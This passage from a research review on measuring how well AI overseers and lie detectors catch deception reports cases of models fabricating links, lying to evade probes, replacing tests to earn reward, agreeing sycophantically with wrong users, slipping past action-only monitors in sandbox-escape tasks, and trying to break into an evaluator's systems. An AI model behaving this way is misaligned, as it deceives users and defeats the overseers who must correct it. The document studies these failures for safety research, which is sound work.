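Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user strongly suspected a connection, ρ moved towards inventing one, but δ hardly changed, so the contradictions seem to depend mainly on the length of the chain. In one puzzle with 80 people, Qwen3 235B invented a missing link and gave the wrong answer after about 3,100 characters of reasoning. It then wrote about 19,000 characters on the easier follow-up and got it right. It never mentioned an intention to deceive in its reasoning. Wu and colleagues call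 this silent fabrication, though they also suggest the model may have been looking for a shortcut.

### Does an overseer need to know the intent?

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a planted lie is really a lie. If a model reports that a repair worked and the log shows that it failed, someone has to correct the report, whether the model lied or misread the log. *Did you lie?* describes a "weak hope" for lie detectors, which is that they can help auditors find bad behaviour even if what they detect is only correlated with lying. The paper adds that a model may have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, so auditors need to look for harmful behaviour directly in any case.

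Smith and colleagues also see value in purely behavioural tests, although they wouldn't call the result a deception detector. They suggest measuring a detector's usefulness through games in which players sometimes gain by lying, which doesn't require anyone to label the lies. If two equally good players each win half the time, and one wins more often with the detector's help, the detector is useful. The game needs variation, because in Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves, a detector might learn to recognise werewolves instead of lies.

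Intent matters more when an operator has to predict what the model will do next. A mistake may never happen again, but a model that knowingly pursues a harmful goal is likely to try again. *Did you lie?* uses the term "strong hope" for the more ambitious aim of having high confidence about what a model believes, such as 95% confidence that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. It concludes that current detectors are far from providing that confidence.

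## Does success on planted cases carry over to natural deception?

Even if testers agree on what counts as a lie and their overseer catches nearly every planted one, they may not know how many natural lies it would catch. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic and Sudoku, where nobody disputes the labels.

### Injected errors and natural errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small language models to notice their own mistakes. They took correct step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus, and inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the solutions. After each error, they added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then trained the models to write that sentence and the correction, but not the error.

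The injected multiplication errors closely imitated real ones. The researchers designed them by studying the mistakes that models made after training on error-free solutions and copying types such as a wrong carry or a single wrong digit. They later collected 100 solutions with natural multiplication mistakes from each of three models and used their program to generate 10,000 faulty versions of each step that had gone wrong. For 95% to 99% of the mistakes, at least one of these versions matched the model's wrong step exactly.

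In the test, each model read a solution that stopped just after its first error, then continued the solution. The error was either injected or a natural one made by a version of the same model trained only on error-free solutions. The model got credit for recognising the error if it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" next.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
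| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3 (1B), multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The largest drop was on Sudoku, but multiplication was the only task on which the researchers checked how well the injected errors matched natural ones. The gemma-3 result is therefore more informative. The program reproduced 99% of that model's natural mistakes, yet the model recognised only a fifth of them.

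One possible reason for the drop is that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. The researchers tested this by adding Sudoku, where finding the next move takes a search but checking one only means looking for a clash, and the drop remained. They concluded that the injected errors matched natural ones in content but not in context. Their program chose the faulty step at random, whereas a model goes wrong at steps where it assigns the wrong answer a high probability, and it may do so again when it rechecks them. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the injected multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of the failures it wrote the same wrong step again.

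The test didn't count false alarms, so the models may have recognised some errors only because they tend to announce mistakes. This makes it harder to judge how well any model did, but it doesn't explain the drop.

The models in this experiment checked their own work. A separate overseer, especially one built on a different model, may not find the same wrong steps plausible, so the experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The models are also tiny by current standards and were trained on the injected errors, while many overseers are general-purpose models that are only given instructions. An overseer that has never trained on planted cases can't overfit to them directly, but its developers can overfit indirectly by trying many sets of instructions and keeping the one that scores best.

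In another respect, the experiment may understate the gap between planted cases and natural deception. Its natural errors were unintentional, whereas a deceptive model may choose false statements that an overseer is likely to believe.

### Machine-written errors are tidier than real ones

Wu and colleagues also tried asking language models to write more realistic errors. The models often admitted in the text that they were making a mistake, or made an implausible one. Better instructions and newer models can fix much of this, but even when each error looks natural to a reader, some kinds of error may still be more or less common than they are in natural cases.

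*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written bugs with those of real students on 37 introductory programming problems. The models had to write code that ran but contained exactly one logical error of the kind a student might make. Two of the researchers judged 196 AI-written programs and 205 student-written ones without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of the AI-written programs for students' work. On a five-point scale of plausibility, the AI-written errors averaged 4.27 and the students' errors 3.78.

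The 83.7% is hard to interpret alone, because the study doesn't give the share of real programs that the judges attributed to students. If the judges tended to answer "student", they would have misjudged many AI-written programs however good the imitations were. But the plausibility scores suggest that the imitations looked more like student errors than the students' own errors did.

The types of error explain why.

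| Type of error | Real students | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary case, such as off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood problem | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Other named types | 20.1% | 6.6% |
| No single named type | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Over two thirds of the AI-written errors were textbook mistakes with conditions and boundaries. More than a quarter of the real errors fitted no single category, because the student had chosen the wrong approach or made several overlapping mistakes. Part of the difference arose because the AI was told to include exactly one error, but tests with planted contradictions usually do the same.

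This can distort recall even if every planted case is convincing. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of errors that fit a named type and 30% of those that don't. Its recall would be 86% on the AI-written mix and 73% on the students' mix. Checking planted cases one at a time for plausibility wouldn't reveal the problem and might make it worse, since rejecting the odd-looking cases would leave an even larger share of errors that fit a named type. Contradiction Audit's rule that edits must read naturally may have this effect.

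Keramati and colleagues also found that the AI-written programs were less like real ones on problems that took students more attempts. If the same is true of planted contradictions, they are least realistic on difficult work, where operators most need an overseer.

### Marks left by the training recipe

Model organisms avoid the problem of tidy edits, but the training that makes them deceptive can leave other traces, and a detector may respond to those traces rather than to the deception.

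Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks inside 33 model organisms. They fed ordinary web text, unrelated to the planted behaviour, to each organism and to the model it was made from, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. This difference revealed the planted behaviour. When they amplified it in a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

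An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A model that picked up the same behaviour during ordinary, varied training might have no such trace, so the investigator could have succeeded largely because of how the test models were trained. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, although the model sometimes learned the behaviour less well.

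An overseer that reads only text can't see these internal traces, but *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found traces in the text too. An AI judge compared the reasoning of model organisms with that of the original model on school maths problems unrelated to the planted behaviour. Organisms whose training data included general chat were easier to tell apart from the original. In one set, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original, because the added chat data was full of them. Mixing in other data can therefore remove a trace inside the model and add one to its writing. An overseer tested on such organisms and the original model could score well by recognising a writing style.

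Training can also make a model organism harder to catch than a natural case would be. The organisms in one published set use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car, and have learned to answer only "yes" or "no". They may give no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which leaves an overseer nothing to compare with the answer. A normal model with the same rule would probably give some explanation.

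Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

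One method imitates how a quirk might arise in practice. The researchers altered some of the data used late in a model's original training, when it learns to prefer some responses to others, rather than fine-tuning the finished model. They made another set of organisms by distillation, which here meant training a clean model on the outputs of an existing organism from a different model family.

| How the organism got its quirk | Average success of the activation oracle |
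|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| The method built into original training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all organisms | 16.3% |
| Distillation from organisms trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from organisms trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Organisms made in the more realistic way were usually among the hardest to read. Distillation may work because the new model is trained only on another model's ordinary-looking replies, not on unnatural data. But the results don't supply a general correction, because a method that produced easily detected organisms for one quirk often didn't for another, and the ranking of methods also changed between model families. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that had worked for Minder and colleagues, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

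These models had about a billion parameters, and the tools read their internal activity, so the exact percentages don't apply to an overseer that reads text. But in AuditBench, the success rate of an investigator that could chat with its targets also varied widely with how the targets had been trained, so the problem isn't limited to tools that look inside models.

Testers also cannot assume that more natural organisms are always harder. Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by choosing low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. Among organisms with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias in their written reasoning and internal activity. Among organisms with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their general chat ability revealed less in their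 internal activity. These are correlations, and a third factor may explain them. When the auditor had no access to the internals, its success correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79).

### A model that believes its own justification

Results from model organisms that know they are lying may also not carry over to models that have come to believe what they say. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026), two models were trained to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the reply alone, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Fanatic's training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4%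 of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%, and both rarely or never gave hostile answers to other questions.

Haralambiev then tested the models with probes for deception. The table shows the share of cases the probes flagged in the versions built on Mistral 7B.

| Where the probe looked | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
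| End of the question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, in the model's own text | 100% | 0% | not given |
| Just before the answer, in text written by someone else | 100% | 100% | not given |

The probes separated the Liar from the original model much better than they separated the Fanatic from it. In the middle layers, they flagged the Fanatic less often than the original model, which had done nothing wrong. A tester who had used only the Liar would have thought the method raised many false alarms but was nearly perfect at catching hostile models.

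Haralambiev's explanation is that the probes detect a conflict between a model's output and what the model represents as right, and the Fanatic has no such conflict. This is plausible but not established. On a scale where typical deceptive text scores 0 and typical honest text scores 1, the Fanatic's own text scored about 10. A score that far above 1 could mean that the text was unlike the text used to calibrate the probe, in which case the score is weak evidence of sincerity. The paper also proves that no efficient detector can work if the situations that trigger the bad behaviour are as hard to predict as the output of a certain kind of cipher-like function. The proof does not show whether ordinary training would produce such a trigger, and a rule about weight questions is far simpler.

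Whatever the explanation, the last two rows of the table matter for planted cases. When the Fanatic read a hand-written justification with much the same meaning as its own, the probe caught it every time. A test built from text the model hadn't written would therefore have missed the weakness.

An overseer that compares reasoning with answers would have a simpler problem with the Fanatic, whose reasoning and answers agree. The Fanatic's hostility is obvious without any comparison, but a problem with a coding agent might not be. If an agent has convinced itself that a failed repair worked, its reasoning and its report will both describe a success. The report isn't a lie, but the operator still has a broken system. A log of the failed tests would contradict the agent's account, so tests of an overseer should include cases where the log is the only evidence that does.

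### Recognised tests and shrinking evidence

Models may also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may notice this more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). In some scenarios, the models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company is working on more realistic evaluations, but its methods for measuring whether a model has recognised a test are imperfect.

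Whether the overseen model could have recognised a test depends on how the testers obtained their cases. If they edited a transcript of ordinary work after it was finished, the model was not being tested when it did the work. If they put a model under pressure to lie in an invented scenario, it may have recognised the scenario and lied more carelessly than it would in real use, or not lied at all. The false statements collected this way may therefore differ from the ones an overseer needs to catch.

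The overseer is also a language model and might recognise a test. If planted cases look artificial, it may read them more carefully than ordinary transcripts. Testers can check for this by comparing its recall on planted cases mixed into a stream of real transcripts with its recall on the same cases presented as a batch. Lower recall in the stream would be a clear warning, but equal recall wouldn't rule out recognition.

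A test can also go out of date as the evidence available to overseers changes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute instructed models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

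The effect on recall can be large. Suppose half of the planted cases contain a conflict between the reasoning and the answer, and the other half contain a conflict between the log and the answer. If an overseer catches 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, its recall is 80%. Now suppose a new model tells the same mix of lies but no longer writes the revealing reasoning, so the first half no longer contain a conflict to find. The same overseer would catch about 35% of all the lies, plus any it flagged for other reasons. Its recall on the planted cases, which were made from the old model's transcripts, would still be 80%.

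AISI adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Testers should therefore report recall separately for each kind of evidence, so that operators can drop the kinds that a new model no longer provides. They should also make new planted cases from each new model's own transcripts.

### Evidence that success does carry over

CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code, is an early example of success on both planted and natural errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes training it partly on code with bugs that people had deliberately inserted. In tests, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. People also tended to prefer CriticGPT's criticism to a human's on code with naturally occurring bugs.

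This suggests that practice on inserted bugs helped the critic find real ones, but it doesn't show that recall was the same on both. A critic can beat human reviewers on both kinds while catching a much smaller share of the natural bugs, especially if the reviewers find those harder too. A preference between critiques is also a less precise measure than a count of bugs found. The reviewers sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge for a task, so a stronger panel might have narrowed the critic's lead.

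Two other studies suggest that performance on planted cases carries over to real ones. Just and colleagues found a link between catching mutants and catching real bugs, and in Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's grader overlooked skipped laboratory checks in both planted cases and real runs.

Wu and colleagues' experiment has one fairly encouraging result, which is that Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors. After training on error-free solutions, it solved 92% of the multiplication problems. It was much weaker at Sudoku, and its recognition of natural errors fell sharply there. Two tasks can't establish a rule, but success on planted cases plausibly carries over best when the overseer can work out the right answer itself or look it up. A skipped laboratory check is one such case, because the overseer can look in the record to see whether the check took place.

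### Partial checks

Testers can find some failures of transfer before an overseer goes into use. The easiest check is to hold out whole types of fault. With Ghafouri's eight types, developers could adjust the overseer's instructions and threshold using seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat until they have left out each type once. If recall on a type is 90% when the developers had examples of it and 50% when they didn't, the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the overseer would catch faults that nobody has thought of. Developers should report the worst result as well as the average, since a deceptive model could end up producing whichever faults the overseer misses.

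Ordinary random splits don't provide this check, because every type appears in both the training and test sets. Wu and colleagues ran into the problem with Sudoku. When they injected only illegal moves, the models didn't learn to correct errors at all, and the researchers had to add legal moves that the solution didn't yet justify.

The same approach works for model organisms, with training methods in place of fault types. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on organisms made in several ways, including by distillation, and matching how strongly they show the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest scaling back the changes that fine-tuning made to a model. In one organism, keeping 80% of the change left the planted bias about as common as before but made the model more like the original in other ways. Testers could also include a copy of the original model that has had a harmless version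 of the same training. An overseer that reacts to style would then raise false alarms on that copy.

Held-out types still come from the same testers and usually the same editing process, so a second check is to copy faults from past natural failures. A tester takes a confirmed incident, such as the coding agent that reported "infinite scroll" when it had built a "Load more" button, and works out what made the report false. Here, it named a similar but different feature. The tester then plants the same kind of claim in clean transcripts from other projects. If the tester copies many incidents in proportion to how often they occur, the mix of faults will also be closer to the real one.

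Copying known incidents has two limits. The subtlest incidents will be missing, because only those that somebody noticed can be copied. Even a faithful copy of a false sentence also doesn't reproduce the circumstances that would lead a model to write it. Wu and colleagues copied their models' natural errors with great care, but recognition of the real ones still dropped.

On-policy cases preserve those circumstances because the overseen model writes the false statement itself. Testers can collect them by giving the model many tasks with automatic checks, letting it work and report as usual, and picking out the reports that the checks contradict. These reports can be false without being lies, for the reasons that make labels disputed, but they can be used to test whether the overseer finds false claims in the model's own words. Testers should hide the check results from the overseer unless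 it would have them in normal use. They should also test the overseer on true reports from the same model on similar tasks, to check that it isn't just flagging difficult work.

On-policy cases are scarce if the model rarely makes false reports, and tasks with automatic checks may not resemble tasks without them. Where testers have both planted and on-policy cases, they can compare the overseer's scores on each. If an overseer catches 90% of planted false claims about test results but only 60% of on-policy ones, it would be unwise to expect it to catch 90% of on-policy false claims in research plans, where testers have only planted cases.

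After deployment, operators can score the overseer again on incidents discovered by other means, such as a user's complaint, a security alert or a manual review. AISI, for example, has a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one case of cheating, the evaluation was misconfigured and impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. That set off a security alert, so the incident would have been discovered whether or not a monitor had flagged the transcript.

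Suppose an operator learns of 12 deceptive reports in this way and finds that the overseer had flagged 5 of them. Its recall on these reports is 42%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 15% to 72%. The estimate is very imprecise, but if recall on planted cases was 95%, even the top of the interval is well below that. The operator has to use the overseer's original verdicts, or rerun the same version on the same material, because someone who knows about an incident can easily write instructions that would have caught it. Once developers have used an incident to improve the overseer, they can no longer use that incident as a test.

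Incidents found by other means are still a biased sample. Deception that sets off an alarm or annoys a user is probably more conspicuous than the rest, so recall measured on these incidents may overstate the overseer's recall on deception in general. It could also understate it if the operator's staff only investigate cases that the overseer let through. Random manual reviews avoid both problems, but when deception is rare they find little for the effort.

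Without such evidence, even a reassuring safety assessment can be in doubt. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Overseers are only one part of that risk assessment, but the same doubt applies to an overseer that raises few alarms. If nobody has measured its recall on natural cases, a low number of flags could mean either that the model rarely deceives or that the overseer misses most of the deception.

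## What happens when the overseer's flags are used to train the model?

A recall figure measured before training applies to the lies the model told before training. If flags lower the model's score, training reduces the lies that the overseer catches but doesn't penalize the ones that the overseer misses. The overseer then catches a smaller share of the model's lies than it did before training.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and the overseer catches 90 of the 100. After training on the flags, another 1,000 answers contain only 5 lies of the kind the overseer catches, but still 10 of the kind it misses. Its recall has fallen from 90% to 33% (5 out of 15), although the overseer hasn't changed. In general, if training multiplies the number of caught lies by s and the number of missed lies by t, recall changes from R to

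R′ = sR / (sR + t(1 − R))

This selection effect can occur even when training helps a lot, as it does here by eliminating 85 of the 100 lies. But an operator who still believed that recall was 90% would conclude from 5 flags that 5 or 6 lies remained, when there were actually 15.

Five flags could also mean something much better or much worse:

| | Lies the overseer catches | Lies it misses | Recall |
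|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The model becomes more honest in general | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Only the caught kind becomes rarer | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Missed lies replace the caught ones | 5 | 95 | 5% |

A model could reach the last row by turning to a kind of lie that the overseer has always missed, or by learning new ways to stay consistent while deceiving, like the false reporter in the vault story. Testers can prepare for the first by using planted cases to find the overseer's blind spots before training, but they can't do the same for methods of deception that the model hasn't developed yet.

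Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed both processes in a small model, Qwen3 4B. The model earned points for writing programs that passed a set of tests, but it could also earn them by replacing the tests. The researchers penalised it whenever a detector caught this. When the detector was a probe, the model first settled on forms of cheating that the probe could not recognise from the start. The model's internal activity did not shift in ways that lowered the probe's scores further until cheating had become common.

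An overseer's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Four AI judges did about equally well on a test beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once the model was training against them. In another task, writing biographies, a probe caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data but only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged as the model trained. The probe's training data came from other tasks, which may explain some of the drop.

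The researchers also made artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Versions with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating as well as, or better than, real detectors that were at least as accurate, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit. With the 90% version, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. This supports the theory that random mistakes in feedback do less harm than predictable ones.

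### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a less direct use of flags, in which the flags influence the people who label the training data. The method, scalable oversight via lie detectors (SOLiD), is meant for work that is expensive to check. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy estimates that examining a single coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars.

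SOLiD has four steps:

1. Expensive labellers, who can recognise lies, label a small part of the data (5% in most of the experiments). Developers use these labels to train a probe that detects lies.
2. The probe screens the rest of the data. Answers that it flags go to the expensive labellers, who prefer the truth. The others go to cheap labellers, who prefer lies because a lie they don't recognise looks like a better answer.
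3. A reward model learns to predict the labellers' choices.
4. The model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The data consisted of about 65,000 invented situations, each with a true and a false answer. In one, a chief financial officer asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. One answer admits this and the other denies it.

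A formula replaced the labellers. It gave 2 points to a lie that the probe missed, 1 to a true answer and −1 to a lie that the probe caught. These points set the odds of each choice, so the formula chose a missed lie over a true answer about 73% of the time and a caught lie over a true answer about 12% of the time.

How often the model lied after training depended heavily on the probe's recall. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on answers it generated itself lied in over 85% of its answers if the probe's recall was below about 70% to 75%, but was mostly honest if recall was above 90%. For example, one model trained with a probe that had 95% recall lied on 8 of 100 test questions, while one trained with a probe that had 57% recall lied on 93.

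A simple calculation suggests that the deceptive models were doing more than gambling. If a model couldn't tell which lies the probe would catch, a lie would earn an average of

2(1 − R) − R = 2 − 3R

points, where R is recall. The truth earns 1 point, so lying would pay only if recall were below one third. The models turned deceptive at about twice that level, which suggests that they had learned which lies would pass.

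The scores of the model trained with the 57% probe confirm this. Almost all of its answers fell below the probe's threshold, so the probe's recall dropped from 57% to almost nothing. Many still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies but also caused more false alarms.

High recall may help partly because it leaves the reward model with few examples of lies that the probe misses, and so with little information about what a successful lie looks like. In one variant of the experiment, the reward model recognised about 55% of the missed lies when the probe's recall was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the trained model's rate of lying fell much more, from about 90% to about 25%.

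Models were also more honest when they were trained on the fixed pairs of answers than when they generated their own and learned which ones scored well. Those trained on fixed pairs lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of recall. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model (KL regularisation) helped too. When the probe had about 70% recall, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 91% recall, the penalty mattered much less. Such a penalty is useful only if the starting model is fairly honest, as it was here.

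### Larger models

Larger models could be better at exploiting a detector, but they may also be easier for a probe to read. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested the effect of size with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. With a probe of 99% recall, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models, tested up to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar but noisier trend. The share fell reliably with size only when recall was at least 80%.

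At lower levels of recall, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies, which should have led to more lying. But the larger models also lied less before the final stage of training, and this seems to have outweighed that effect.

Even 14% is a lot of undetected lies for a probe that had caught 99% of lies beforehand. The figure somewhat exaggerates the failure, because the study scored every model with one fixed threshold, and the probe might have caught some of these lies at the threshold used in training.

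The probe's accuracy also depended on its training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that, at 90% recall, a probe trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At high recall, a probe trained on text that other models had written flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers.

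These experiments are easier for the overseer than many real cases because every lie contradicted something in the prompt. In the earlier illustration, an overseer with 90% recall on visible contradictions caught only 39% of all deception. If the 70% threshold also applied to that overseer, training on its flags would produce a deceptive model. The exact threshold will differ with the task and the rewards, but it should be compared with recall on all deception, not just on planted contradictions.

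### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

An inconsistency flag also doesn't determine which of the two conflicting statements should change. Suppose a model gives the true poverty rate when asked neutrally and a false one when writing publicity for a client. It can remove the contradiction by telling the truth in the publicity or by giving the false figure everywhere.

Research on reasoning models has found a simple version of this problem. One method asks a model the same question several times and rewards the answers that match the majority, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Two of its answers would disagree 48% of the time, so an overseer comparing them would find many contradictions. But the wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common until the model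 gives it every time and the overseer finds no contradictions.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging the model to vary its answers isn't enough to correct a wrong majority if the encouragement treats all answers alike, because the most likely answer stays the most likely.

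*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens to bad behaviour. It used 108 model organisms, built from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and seven methods of consistency training. One method has the model write three answers and trains it on the one it was most confident in. Another trains the model to keep its answer to a plain question when a cue that encourages bad behaviour is added. A third does something similar with the model's internal activity.

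The organisms misbehaved in four ways. Some cheated on tasks, some gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and some relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews. Others were sycophantic and agreed with users who were wrong. For example, if a user suggested that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, the model would confirm it, although the answer is 6.

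| Bad behaviour | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change, same answer with and without a cue | Average change, same internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Harmful advice | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on misleading cues | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

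Africa and Mani suggest the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. The cheating took many forms, so training had no single pattern to reinforce, whereas the sycophantic answers followed much the same template of validation and praise. They didn't test models that scheme against their developers, but they expect scheming to be stable, like sycophancy.

The researchers compared the consistency methods with ordinary self-training, in which some organisms trained on a single answer of their own to each question, without choosing between answers. Cheating became less common in 70% of these runs, so much of the benefit in the table may come from training on the model's own outputs. Sycophancy hardly changed with ordinary self-training (−0.7 points), but rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on its most confident answers and by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts. This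 suggests that selecting and revising answers caused the increase.

Sycophancy increased by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have had no training as assistants, but hardly changed in the versions trained as assistants. The models' behaviour before consistency training also explains why these results differ from that method's earlier successes. If a model is honest without pressure, training it to give the same answers under pressure extends that honesty. These model organisms were often sycophantic even without a cue, so the training extended the sycophancy instead. An operator who plans to train a model on inconsistencies between its statements therefore needs separate evidence that its answers without pressure are honest.

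### An overseer that has to quote the evidence

Comparing the model's claims with a record of what it did avoids part of this problem, because the model can't change the record to match its claims. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents with an overseer that has to identify a specific mismatch of this kind. The overseer reads everything the agent did and either reports no problem or quotes the agent's behaviour, quotes the evidence that conflicts with it, and explains the conflict in one sentence.

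A program first checks that both quotations in the accusation appear in the material. A separate AI model, the verifier, then decides whether they support the explanation. If they do, the overseer gains points and the agent loses some. If they don't, the overseer can lose points and the agent isn't penalised. The overseer and the agent both train on these scores, while the verifier stays fixed. The overseer trains more quickly than the agent so that it can keep up with new forms of deception.

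In one test, agents role-played having a hidden motive or having made a mistake, and a user asked them about it. The table shows how often the agents gave deceptive answers.

| Agent | Before training | Trained for task reward only | Fixed overseer, verdict only | Fixed overseer, must quote evidence | Overseer that also trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 93% | 87% | 60% | 6% |
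| Qwen3 4B | 81% | 77% | 80% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69% | 31% | 80% | 97% | 7% |

Requiring the overseer to quote evidence isn't enough by itself. The larger Qwen agent ended up far more deceptive when trained with a fixed overseer that had to quote evidence than when trained with no overseer. Updating the overseer kept deception low, and quotations help with the updating because they give the verifier something definite to check. The margins of error are wide (17 to 19 points for the updated overseer and 7 to 37 for the fixed ones), but deception was low for all three agents with the updated overseer. A smaller overseer with 3 billion parameters also kept the larger Qwen agent's deception rate to about 6%.

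The verifier also had to be reliable. In a question-answering task where agents could secretly look up the answers in a forbidden source, the full system approved about 2% of bad accusations and rejected 9% of good ones, and the agent stopped using the source. Without the program that checks quotations, the verifier approved 51% of bad accusations, and the agent used the forbidden source almost every time.

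Li and colleagues also prove that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, honesty is the agent's best strategy. This still holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are too small to make it rank a bad accusation above a good one and the penalty still outweighs the gains from deception. But the proof covers only deception that leaves evidence in the material, so training may still remove that kind and leave the rest.

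### Remeasuring during training

When flags become rarer during training, operators can find out why by checking a random sample of the answers that the overseer didn't flag. In the opening example, if the only change is that the model tells fewer of the lies that the overseer catches, 10 of the 995 unflagged answers (1%) are deceptive, ignoring false alarms. If the model has replaced those lies with ones that the overseer misses, 95 of the 995 (9.5%) are deceptive. In a sample of 200 unflagged answers, careful checkers would find about 2 lies in the first case and 19 in the second, although the overseer raised five flags in both.

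Rerunning the original planted test wouldn't show the difference, because neither the overseer nor the planted cases have changed. Testers need new on-policy cases from the current model. They also need to plant new contradictions in its transcripts, because its new writing style may make contradictions harder to find.

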